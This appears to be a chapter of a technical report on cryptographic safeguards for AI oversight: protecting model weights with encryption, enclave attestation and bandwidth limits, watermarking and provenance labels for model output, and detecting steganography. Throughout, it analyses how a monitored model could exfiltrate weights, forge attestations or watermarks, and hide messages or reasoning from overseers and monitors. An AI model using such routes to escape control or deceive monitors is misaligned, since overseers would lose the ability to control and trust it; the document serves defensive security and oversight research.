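Developers usually encrypt stored weights with AES under a *data key*. A *key management service* (KMS) then encrypts the data key with a master key. It keeps the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but never releases them. A thief who copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key still needs the KMS to decrypt either.

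Model weights can be large enough to reach the limits on how much data a cipher can safely encrypt. In AES-GCM, a common mode that also detects tampering, a single message can hold at most about 69 gigabytes, so one terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the most detailed public design for protecting weights in use, warns that encrypting too many models under one key can exceed a cipher's safe limits.

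The design assumes that encrypted weights are "opaque and impossible to decrypt without access to the encryption key", so developers can keep them in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage. Only scenario C would expose those files directly.

A thief has easier ways to get encrypted weights than breaking the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a cloud administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights and edits the key management service (KMS) policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them. A coding agent with administrator rights could do the same without any skill in cryptanalysis.

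### In transit

Suppose a developer sends a terabyte of unencrypted weights from a training cluster to a data centre over TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. The two ends first run a key exchange, often on an elliptic curve, and then encrypt the weights with AES under the resulting key. Someone who records the traffic gets the public messages of the key exchange and the encrypted weights. In scenario A they can later compute the AES key from those messages and decrypt the weights, even though AES itself is no weaker.

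Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "harvest now, decrypt later" among the threats to model weights. In this attack, an adversary collects encrypted data and stores it until it can be decrypted. The NSA advisory that Tsai quotes warns that adversaries are already doing this. Switching to a post-quantum key exchange protects only the data a developer sends afterward.

Weights lose their value faster than many other secrets. Encrypted weights recorded in 2026 and decrypted ten years later would probably be obsolete, whereas a user's medical history would still be sensitive. But anyone who already has a practical attack on the elliptic curve in use could decrypt their recordings immediately.

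Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose encrypting the weights before sending them. This reduces the exposure, because an attacker who records the transfer and breaks the key exchange gets only weights that are still encrypted under the data key. However, the data key also has to reach the machine that runs the model.

### In use

A model produces text by multiplying its weights by other numbers, billions of times per token. AES turns each weight into random-looking bits that can't be used in this arithmetic. Doubling the encrypted form of 0.7, for example, doesn't give the encrypted form of 1.4. The processor therefore needs the unencrypted weights.

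*Homomorphic encryption* allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for large models. The leading schemes also rely on structured lattices, so they would fail in scenario B.

*Confidential computing* limits where the decrypted weights can exist. The hardware sets up an *enclave*, an isolated area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. Before anyone sends the enclave a secret, the hardware provides an *attestation*, a signed statement about what software the enclave is running.

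*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to chipmaker AMD's attested hardware, lists the cryptography that users have to trust: AES to encrypt memory, the P-384 elliptic curve to sign attestations, and SHA-384 to fingerprint software. It also points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. An approved program with a bug that leaks weights would still pass attestation.

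### How a machine gets the key

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key management service (KMS) releases the data key only to an enclave that proves what it is running. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which the design cites as an example, works this way, and Amazon's documentation names most of the algorithms used.

1. The enclave starts, and the system computes SHA-384 fingerprints of its software, called *measurements*.
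2. The enclave creates a temporary RSA key pair.
3. The Nitro hypervisor, which separates the enclave from everything else on the machine, signs a document containing the measurements, the time and the temporary public key. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, identifies the signature algorithm as P-384 and explains that the accompanying certificate expires after three hours.
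4. The enclave sends this document and the encrypted data key to the KMS over TLS. It has no network connection of its own, so untrusted software on the host machine relays the messages.
5. The KMS checks the signature against Amazon's root certificate and the measurements against its policy.
6. If both are right, the KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists RSA with a padding method called OAEP as the only valid algorithm for this step.
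7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights with AES.

If an administrator alters the enclave's program, its measurements change and the KMS does not release the key. An administrator who copies the relayed messages gets only encrypted data.

### Attestation on an accelerator

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the computer's main processor and need their own attestation. Nvidia keeps much of its system secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from patents, public code and intercepted messages.

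Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it certifies with the identity key. A checking program in the main processor's enclave then follows a chain of five certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. If the chain is valid, the program requests a signed report with 64 measurement records and compares them with reference values from Nvidia. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

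The enclave and the GPU also agree on a master secret. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, they do this by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which today usually uses an elliptic curve. Gu and colleagues list the 44 keys that the system derives from this secret. The weights are encrypted with AES-GCM and travel to the GPU through shared memory that the host can read. They are unencrypted inside the GPU's own memory. Nvidia's security model doesn't cover attempts to probe that memory, which would probably destroy the chip.

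Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between GPUs and withholds session keys until attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to an entire rack.

### How each step fails

| Step | Algorithm | Fails first in |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | AES | Scenario C |
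| Measuring the enclave's software | SHA-384 | Scenario C |
| Signing the enclave's attestation | P-384 elliptic curve | Scenario A |
| Sending the data key to the enclave | RSA, inside a TLS connection | Scenario A, or B if TLS uses ML-KEM |
| Proving the GPU's identity | Elliptic curve | Scenario A |
| Agreeing on keys with the GPU | Diffie–Hellman | Scenario A if it uses an elliptic curve |
| Sending weights to the GPU | AES-GCM | Scenario C |

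In scenario A, someone who can forge the hypervisor's signature can write an attestation document that lists the approved measurements along with their own public key. The KMS accepts the document and encrypts the data key to that public key. The three-hour expiry doesn't help, because the forger can sign a new document at any time. With the data key and the encrypted file from less secure storage, the forger can decrypt the weights.

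A second attack in scenario A requires no forgery. Someone who has recorded the KMS's reply to a genuine enclave can break the TLS key exchange and then the RSA encryption inside it. Using ML-KEM for the connection would stop this in scenario A, even if the inner layer remained RSA. Anyone who controlled the host while it loaded the weights onto a GPU could also have recorded the shared memory and might later derive all 44 keys. These recordings can still be attacked after an upgrade, whereas a forged attestation is useless once the KMS stops accepting the old signature scheme.

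Attested hardware may be less affected by the reported elliptic-curve weakness than signed tool outputs and logs. AMD and Amazon use P-384, which outside cryptographers think might still be usable. Most of the other mechanisms use 256-bit curves.

Attestation is also harder to upgrade. Otto reports that the NSA wants operators to build in crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic scheme quickly, but an identity key burned into a chip allows little of this. Moving these GPUs to post-quantum attestation may therefore require new hardware, or at least new certificates from Nvidia for keys that the firmware generates.

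In scenario C, a thief may be able to recover the weights from the encrypted file alone. A weakness in SHA-384 would also make the measurements unreliable. A monitored model that helped write the enclave's program and could find collisions might prepare two versions with the same measurement, one that passes an audit and another that leaks weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic are unusual in naming breakthroughs in cryptanalysis as a risk, and they mention AES-GCM and SHA-384 specifically. For such risks, they recommend watching for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and patching them promptly. These measures wouldn't help against a monitored model that knows an unpublished attack. They also cite RAND's recommendation that developers facing the most capable attackers employ experts to look for unknown flaws, who could find the weakness before anyone exploits it.

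### Attacks that needed no new mathematics

The published attacks that defeated attested hardware have relied on physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that equipment costing under $1,000 was enough to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The stolen keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines, which the researchers used to run AI workloads without enclave protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

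*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the way processors apply AES to memory, and concludes that a fix would require hardware changes. Neither attack broke AES itself. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. AMD's security model already assumes that whoever hosts the machine won't physically attack it.

Both attacks require someone to install a device inside the computer, so they are much harder in a guarded data centre, and a monitored model would need a human accomplice. Cryptanalysis requires no physical access and could do wider damage. Someone who extracts a key from one chip can impersonate only that chip, and the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. But someone who worked out the private key behind a manufacturer's root certificate could fake any number of machines, and revoking individual chips' certificates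 would not stop them.

### Security levels and current practice

RAND's report defines five levels of security for weights according to the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber organisations, including state-sponsored groups |
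| SL5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority |

The security levels cover much more than encryption. Irregular, a co-author's company, lists 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, provided that the enclave resists physical attacks, generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights, and runs only audited and signed code. The processors that TEE.fail defeated don't resist physical attacks by themselves, so the building's security would have to compensate.

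RAND designed the security levels around human attackers, and no single level fits a monitored model well. A coding agent may have an insider's access, which is covered at SL3, but if it is also a strong cryptanalyst, it has a skill more typical of attackers at SL5. A developer that has reached SL3 therefore can't assume it is secure against its own model.

Developers publish little about which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading companies are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may be starting on SL4. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes for the top level.

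Anthropic has published more specific security measures than most developers. In May 2025 it announced stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. The next month, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described the company's work on enclaves as research. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models but did not say how.

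### Keys by hand and fewer copies

A developer who owns both the key server and the machines doesn't need public-key cryptography to secure the connection between them. When staff install a machine, they can load a random 256-bit key onto it by hand. The server later encrypts the data key with AES under that machine's key and adds a MAC. This works in scenarios A and B. For 10,000 machines, the installed keys total only 320 kilobytes.

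A MAC made with the installed key can also replace the attestation signature. But the MAC identifies the machine, not its software, so the hardware must let only the approved program use the key. *TEE Anchor* likewise proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, though as a defence against physical attacks.

If someone stole an installed key, they could decrypt any old messages they had recorded. To prevent this, the server and the machine can both replace the key with its hash every day and delete the old one. Since nobody can reverse the hash in scenarios A and B, today's key doesn't reveal yesterday's. A courier could also steal the key, so the developer can combine it with a random number, as in a one-time pad, and have one employee carry the result and another carry the random number. Neither employee can recover the key alone.

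Delivery by hand is harder for developers who rent machines from a cloud company, because their staff may not be allowed into the building. These developers would have to keep using attestation until the hardware supports post-quantum signatures.

The one-time pad can also protect stored backups in scenario C. The developer encrypts a terabyte of weights with a terabyte of random data and stores the result and the random data in different buildings, so a thief who steals one disk learns nothing about the weights. The method is much less useful for delivery, since carrying a terabyte of random data to a machine is no easier than carrying the weights.

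Every extra copy of a model adds a machine that holds unencrypted weights and needs a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying unencrypted copies left over from training. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a machine needs to decrypt weights, which would give a forger fewer chances to request a key. RAND says most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights directly, so developers can give them an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

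### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

RAND observes that leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes theft easier to detect or prevent. If the only connection out of the machines that hold the weights carries 1 Mbit/s, sending one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. This delay holds in all three scenarios because it doesn't depend on cryptography, but it does require a bandwidth limit that the model can't change, such as a physically slow link.

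Ordinary use of a model can fit within such a limit because text uses little bandwidth. If a thousand users each receive 30 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the total is about 0.96 Mbit/s.

A bandwidth limit has to apply to all the machines holding the weights as a group. If 1,000 machines each hold a copy and each have their own 1 Mbit/s connection, they can send different parts of the file at the same time and finish in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. But a group serving a million users needs far more than 1 Mbit/s in total. If monitoring kept stolen data to 1% of the 1,000 machines' combined traffic, the theft would take about nine days. Bandwidth limits work best where weights are present but users are few, such as in training clusters, backup storage and internal test systems.

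A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the 93 days to 23 but makes the model somewhat worse. The overseer should base the limit on the smallest version still worth stealing.

The limit also has to cover encrypted copies, because a thief who already has one needs only the 32-byte data key, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 Mbit/s. Knowledge of how to build a model is also hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that developers can keep weights on a few secured servers, but that the techniques used to produce them can leak in a conversation.

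## Watermarks and signed provenance labels

Encryption and bandwidth limits help keep a model's weights in one place, but its output has to leave. When someone pastes a paragraph of that output into an email or a training set, the overseer's logs don't go with it. Developers therefore put evidence of origin in the output itself. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a text or image. A *provenance label* is a signed note in a file, stating which tool made the file.

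An overseer can use these marks to trace a fake invoice or a threatening message to the model that wrote it. A developer can also filter marked text out of training data, so that a model has less influence over its successor. A company can reject marked text in a form that asks for a human reviewer's independent opinion.

The software that picks each word adds the watermark, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without watermarking. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with enforcing watermarks on openly released models. Messages that a model chooses to hide in its text are a separate problem.

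### The green list, step by step

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed biasing this choice for each new token.

1. The software feeds the previous token, or the last few, into a function with a secret key and gets a random-looking number. AES or the hash function SHA-3 can serve as the function.
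2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a *green list*, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a *red list* with the rest.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It picks the next token using the adjusted probabilities, then makes a new split for the token after that.

With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9% because nothing else fits, its probability stays above 99%. The watermark therefore rarely causes a mistake, though it is weak in predictable text such as famous quotations and most computer code.

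To check a text, someone with the key recomputes every split and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require access to the model.

### Testing for the mark

A writer who doesn't know the lists should choose a green token with probability γ each time. In a text of T tokens, the expected number of green tokens is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the text has g green tokens, then

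z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

Suppose T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high under the bell-curve approximation, or about one in 75,000 by the exact calculation. A university that used g = 130 as its threshold for a million human-written essays of 200 tokens would wrongly flag about 13.

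Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z > 4, where the predicted false-positive rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵. They tested about 500 marked passages of roughly 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. These contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of the marked passages. It flagged none of the human-written passages, but a sample of 500 is far too small to confirm a rate of three in 100,000.

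The formula can also underestimate the false-positive rate. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports false-positive rates above the theoretical ones for texts of the same length, with 12 to 56 of 500 texts wrongly flagged depending on the threshold. Repetition can inflate the count of green tokens. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article about Barack Obama scores a green token every time it uses the full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. An overseer should also measure the false-positive rate on text known to be human-written before accusing anyone.

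All of this assumes that the splits look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers call a keyed function with this property a *pseudorandom function*. If the software uses AES or SHA-3, the assumption fails only in scenario C.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, marks text with less effect on the model's word choices. It hashes the last four tokens with a secret key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. The candidate with the higher first score wins each pair in the first round, the second round uses the second score, and so on, with ties settled at random. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds and replace the individual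 matches with a faster calculation.

A single round shows how the scheme preserves the model's probabilities. Suppose "grey" has a 90% probability and "overcast" 10%. If "grey" has the higher score, it loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 99% of the time. If it has the lower score, it wins only when both candidates are "grey", which happens 81% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so "grey" wins exactly 90% of the time overall. In the green-list scheme with δ = 2, the corresponding figures are about 98.5% and 55%, which average 77%.

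To detect the mark, someone with the key averages the scores of the tokens in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should score higher.

Google tested SynthID-Text on live users by comparing ratings for about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot. The rates of positive and negative ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026).

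Dathathri and colleagues explicitly assume that the hash is a pseudorandom function. They rely on this assumption to claim that outsiders cannot compute the scores and that the scores behave enough like coin flips for the probabilities to average out. Both claims should hold in scenarios A and B if the scheme uses a standard hash function. An overseer who deploys such a scheme should check that nobody has substituted a faster function not designed for cryptography.

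### Marks that nobody can notice

A scheme that changes the model's probabilities leaves a bias that statistical tests can in principle reveal. The cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir therefore proposed a stricter standard, *undetectability*, which means that no efficient observer without the keys can distinguish the marked model from the original (Lin, Shahabi and Song, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, 2026). The green-list scheme is detectable by this definition, according to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025).

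In Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, the model generates the start of each response with ordinary randomness until the opening is very unlikely to recur in another response. A keyed function of that opening then supplies the random numbers for the rest. The scheme's undetectability depends only on the existence of one-way functions. The watermark survives little editing, however, because the detector has to reproduce the exact input to the keyed function.

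*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to make a watermark both undetectable and resistant to editing. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits change. In a *pseudorandom code*, the encoded messages look random to anyone without the key.

In a simplified version, each token is a single bit. The software generates a fresh codeword for each response and uses it in place of random numbers, so each bit of the text tends to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detection key is a secret list of small groups of positions, chosen so that every codeword has an even number of 1s in each group. In unmarked text, only about half the groups have an even number of 1s.

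Suppose the key lists 1,000 groups of three positions, and 10% of the bits in the text differ from the codeword. Each group then passes with probability (1 + 0.8³) / 2, or 75.6%. The detector finds about 756 passing groups, which is 16 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. If editing raises the share of differing bits to 20%, about 608 groups still pass, almost seven standard deviations above chance.

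The undetectability of these watermarks depends on the hardness of problems from coding theory. In *learning parity with noise* (LPN), an attacker sees many equations about secret bits, some of them wrong, and tries to tell them from pure noise. Christ and Gunn's scheme relies on either a strong form of the assumption that LPN is hard, or a weaker form plus a second assumption, *planted XOR*, that it is hard to spot a small group of hidden relations among random data. LPN is related to the problem behind McEliece, so an advance against code-based cryptography could break these watermarks while AES and lattice-based cryptography remained secure.

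*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) applies the same codes to pictures. An image generator starts from random noise, and the codeword sets the sign of each noise value.

Researchers have weakened many published watermarks without breaking a standard cipher or hash function. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that practical watermarks based on pseudorandom codes fall short of 128-bit security.

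Even when a watermark has no formal guarantee, outsiders may struggle to establish that it is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) examined Claude's responses without the key, but the planned test was inconclusive. One Claude model's word choices shifted in a way that a watermark could explain, but an unmarked open model showed a shift just as large. A second Claude model showed a similar shift after Anthropic later marked it, which favours the watermark as the explanation. An outside overseer who needs a firm answer still has to use the provider's detector.

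### Signed labels on files

C2PA is an open standard for provenance labels, which are stored in a file's metadata rather than hidden in its content. When Claude creates a file such as a PNG or JPEG image, the software adds a signed note stating that Claude made or processed it. The signature covers a fingerprint of the content, so the label fails verification if someone copies it to a different picture. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software also use C2PA.

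Signed provenance labels depend on signatures that cannot be forged. If a label uses RSA or elliptic curves, a forger in scenario A could give an AI-generated picture a camera maker's label, or give a genuine photograph an AI company's label to discredit it. Labels on old files, like old logs, would need timely renewal.

Anyone can check a C2PA label with a public key. But the key for detecting a green-list or SynthID-Text watermark, like a MAC key, also lets its holder create the watermark, so providers tend to run the detector themselves instead of sharing the key.

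### Noticing, removing, forging and misattributing

Overseers can lose a watermark's protection in four ways, and cryptanalysis affects them very differently.

A strong cryptanalyst could break the undetectability of Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme or of a pseudorandom code and so notice the mark. This does limited damage by itself, because a mark that people can notice is still useful for tracing. Christ and Gunn value undetectability mainly as a guarantee of quality, since a change that nobody can detect can't make the text noticeably worse. They allow that a watermark may not strictly need it.

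Skill at cryptanalysis gives a model little help in removing watermarks or provenance labels. Removing a watermark depends mostly on how much of the text is changed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens that are all green. An editor who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can produce at most 400 red ones, which still leaves z at about 6.3. An editor who doesn't know the lists would produce about 200 on average, so in this example knowing the whole key at most doubles the effect of each change. Rewriting every word removes the mark without any cryptanalysis, as Anthropic acknowledges. C2PA labels are even easier to remove, because taking a screenshot or converting a file can strip the metadata.

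A model that could break cryptography would gain most from forging watermarks. Most watermarks offer *soundness*, meaning that text written independently of the key will almost never pass the test. Lin and colleagues explain that soundness holds against unlimited computing power, but it covers only writers whose text has no connection with the key. A monitored model has seen a lot of marked text, since it reads its own output. If it could also break the keyed function, it could put the developer's mark on anything it wrote elsewhere, or on someone else's words.

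Lin and colleagues therefore define *unforgeability* to mean that an attacker who has seen many marked responses cannot produce a text that passes the test unless it closely resembles one of them. The definition has to exempt similar texts because a mark that survives editing will also appear on edited copies. Their scheme combines an ordinary digital signature with a hash function that detects whether two texts are similar, and hides the result in the model's output. It tolerates substituted words and can recover the original passage, so the overseer can see what somebody changed.

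The text must be long enough to carry the signature. If each token could hold one hidden bit, a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature would need at least 512 tokens, and a 2,420-byte ML-DSA-44 signature at least 19,360. Switching to a post-quantum signature is therefore much harder for a watermark than for a log or a C2PA label.

A genuine watermark can cause misattribution, as a forged one can. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release and has Claude clean up, translate or format it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect, but confirms that a translation carries the mark. A monitored model that had to summarise an employee's complaint about it could therefore, without breaking any cryptography, produce a marked version that a filter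 later discards as AI-generated.

| Scheme | Assumption | Claim that rests on it | Fails first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Pseudorandom function | Outsiders cannot compute the lists | Scenario C |
| SynthID-Text | Pseudorandom function | Outsiders cannot compute the scores, and word probabilities average out | Scenario C |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | One-way function | Nobody can notice the mark | Scenario C |
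| Christ and Gunn | LPN, in one version with planted XOR | Nobody can notice the mark, even though it survives editing | Scenario C, or earlier if LPN fails |
| Lin and colleagues | Signature scheme and special hash function | Nobody can forge the mark on unrelated text | Depends on the signature scheme |
| C2PA | Signature scheme | Nobody can forge a label | Scenario A with RSA or elliptic curves |

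### What the law requires

In the EU, companies that make or use AI have had to label authentic-looking synthetic content since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must mark generated content in machine-readable form. Organisations using the systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest (Aesop Academy, 2026).

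In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the drafters set a 200-token threshold for text because marking can reduce the quality of very short passages. The worked example with 130 green tokens is exactly 200 tokens long.

Systems already on the market had a transition period that apparently ended on 2 December 2026, the start date for the marking duty given in BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. By then most Claude models carried the text watermark, according to the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

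California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as the EU rules (Maxwell, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, 2026). The state amended it on 30 September. The current duties apply to images, video and audio (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers nearly any generative system that the public in California can access.

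Where technically feasible, providers must embed a hidden disclosure containing their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A C2PA label that disappears when someone re-saves the file probably wouldn't meet that standard on its own, so providers may need to add a watermark.

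Californian providers must also offer a free tool for checking these disclosures. Easy access to a watermark detector weakens security because a forger can use its results to find out which attempts pass. Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise watching for users who submit many slight variations of the same text. The Californian law permits reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to selected groups, including regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses.

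### Changing keys and keeping records

A provider can limit the damage from a compromised watermark key by changing keys regularly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest choosing one of several keys at random for each response, which also makes the pattern harder to learn from the output. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) uses many keys to detect forgeries, since a forger knows little about the full set.

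Each extra key gives unmarked text another chance to be wrongly identified as watermarked. A provider that changes keys monthly has 100 keys after a little over eight years, and must try all of them on a text of unknown date. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵, each test needs a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the threshold from z = 4 to about z = 5. For a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, the minimum rises from 129 green tokens to 136, so a text with 130 would be identified as watermarked if the provider had one key but not if it had 100.

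New keys don't help if the model has broken the keyed function itself, because it could attack each new key in the same way. A private record of what the system generated still helps. If a text carries the mark but resembles nothing in the record, the overseer has good reason to suspect a forgery. Like comparing full log copies, this check works even in scenario C, provided that the record is complete and the model cannot write to it.

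Dathathri and colleagues discuss keeping records of past outputs as an alternative to watermarks, but object that this requires scale, coordination and access to every user's conversations. Storage is manageable, since a service that produces a billion responses daily, each with 500 tokens of about four bytes, generates two terabytes of text a day. Privacy is the greater obstacle. Storing only fingerprints of short phrases would reveal less, but anyone with the record could still check whether it contained a phrase they guessed, and matching text against it would again depend on a hash function. For images, the unique identifier that California requires could help a provider find the matching entry quickly.

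An overseer should treat a detected mark as one piece of evidence, alongside records, access logs and the circumstances in which the text appeared. The one-in-90,000 figure accounts only for detections that happen by chance. If there is a 1% probability that a marked text is forged, a higher z-score doesn't reduce that probability. Anthropic warns that its own mark isn't conclusive and shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

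Text without a watermark may still have come from a model. The passage may be too short for detection, someone may have rewritten it, or the model may use no watermark or a different key. A filter for watermarked text can keep most of a model's ordinary output out of a training set, but not text the model has written to evade the filter. If a review has to come from a human, the overseer should check who submitted it, whether or not the text is watermarked.

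## Detecting hidden messages in model output

Developers put watermarks in a model's output, but a monitored model might also hide messages there for a reader other than the overseer. *Steganography* hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, images or actions so that only the intended reader knows it is there. Encryption hides only the message's content, so an overseer who finds a block of random characters in an email can see that the sender has a secret and can refuse to deliver the email.

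Many overseers monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to catch unwanted plans. This works only if the text has no second meaning that the monitor misses. The same problem arises when an overseer reads the messages between AI agents working together. *Steganography in Large Language Models* warns that hidden messages could make collusion between agents practically undetectable, and reports that such collusion can arise indirectly from optimisation pressure, without anyone teaching it on purpose. Recent evaluations suggest that current models still struggle to hide their reasoning as they write it out (*NEST*, which covers 34 models) or to pass short messages unnoticed under standard conditions (*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*). However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports weak evidence that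 the model may be harder to monitor.

### The prisoners' problem

The theory goes back to a puzzle from 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads every one, and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. They therefore have to hide their plans in messages that look innocent.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that Simmons's puzzle grew out of plans for monitoring a nuclear test ban. A country hosting another country's equipment would want to check that the outgoing messages contained only the agreed data. Simmons found that the host could see exactly what it expected in a message and still miss a second message hidden in it. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the second message could be as hard as breaking the cryptography that authenticated the first.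 Digital signatures could carry hidden data too, so an overseer should not let a monitored model produce its own signatures.

In AI oversight, the overseer is the warden and the monitored model is Alice. Bob could be another agent, a second copy of the model, or the same model reading its own notes later.

### Hiding from a warden with unlimited computing power

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's task of detecting hidden messages as a statistical test. The warden must decide whether a message came from the probability distribution of ordinary messages or from that of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the difference between the two distributions by their *relative entropy*, in bits. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and the warden can do no better than guess, however much computing power is available.

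Suppose that 50% of a model's ordinary replies end with a question, compared with 55% of its replies with hidden content, and that the two kinds of reply are otherwise alike. The relative entropy is about 0.007 bits per reply. By Cachin's bound, a warden who judges each reply alone and never flags an ordinary one will miss at least 99.5% of those with hidden content. Over 2,000 replies, however, the warden would expect about 1,000 questions from a model that hides nothing, with a standard deviation of about 22. A model that hides content in every reply would average 1,100, about 4.5 standard deviations higher. An imperfect method of hiding therefore becomes easier to detect the more the model uses it, if the warden keeps records and knows what to count.

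Cachin assumes that Alice and Bob share a secret key and that everyone, including the warden, knows the distribution of ordinary messages. Perfect hiding is easy if ordinary messages are random bits, because a message encrypted with a one-time pad also looks like random bits. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The result depends on how accurately it describes ordinary messages.

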